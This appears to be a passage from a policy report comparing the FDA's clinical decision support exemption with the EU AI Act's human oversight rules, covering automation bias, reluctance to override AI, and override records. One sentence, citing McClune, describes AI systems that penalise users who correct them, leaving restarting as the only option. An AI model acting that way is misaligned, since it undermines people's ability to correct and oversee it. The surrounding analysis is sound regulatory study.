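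US law excludes some medical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which exempts it from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. The software must meet four criteria to qualify, one of which is that health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives nonbinding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by the agency's Danielle Faruq and Aneesh Deoras, gives the FDA's reasoning that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore generally fails the test of independent review.

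For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from a few familiar measurements. If the same program predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, the agency would oversee it as a device. The agency would also oversee software as a device if it analyses a patient's information and raises an alert for sepsis or stroke.

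Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA moved its concern about urgency from one criterion to another without changing its overall approach. The law firm adds that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer whose software gives a warning two days ahead may not know whether the device rules apply.

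### Responsibility without the means to intervene

Critics argue that the EU rules put a person in charge without making sure that person can do the job. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody specifies who this person is or how to enforce the requirement, and that AI systems penalise the person who is supposed to override them. For example, if a model doesn't treat a user's correction as normal, the user's only option may be to start over. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for paying little attention to overseers' responsibilities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that the law relies on human oversight without evidence that it works.

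People may also be reluctant to override an AI. In comments to the Science Media Centre, Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London suggests that an expert may decide agreeing with an AI is less risky than having to defend overruling it if something goes wrong. Employers may not notice this reluctance, because some have barely considered what oversight involves. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight.

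The law already addresses part of this criticism. Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the companies that supply and use the systems, not on the individual operator, and they require authority, support and a way to stop the system. Human oversight is only one of several requirements, and Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after the others have been met. There is also some official advice on how to comply, such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The claim that no evidence supports oversight is too strong, since the intensive care physicians at Imperial College stopped 83% of unsafe doses. But people caught far fewer errors in other experiments, so a law can't assume that a reviewer will be effective.

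The critics are right that the two articles set no minimum catch rate and no minimum time for review. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where it generally forbids a deployer to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. For most other systems, a company could appoint a trained operator, install a stop button and still allow only ten seconds per decision. Whether that counts as effective oversight will depend on how authorities and courts interpret "effective".

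The FDA's approach avoids part of this problem. If a doctor has no time to review a recommendation, the agency doesn't exempt the software on the basis of the doctor's judgement, so the developer has to meet the medical device rules. But those rules don't give the doctor more time once a hospital is using the software.

Override records can help show who had the means to prevent an accident. If they show that an operator had eight seconds to check an output and no access to the original data, investigators have good reason to look at how the employer organised the work. The employer could have found the same problem earlier by reviewing accepted outputs and timing how long operators had to check them.
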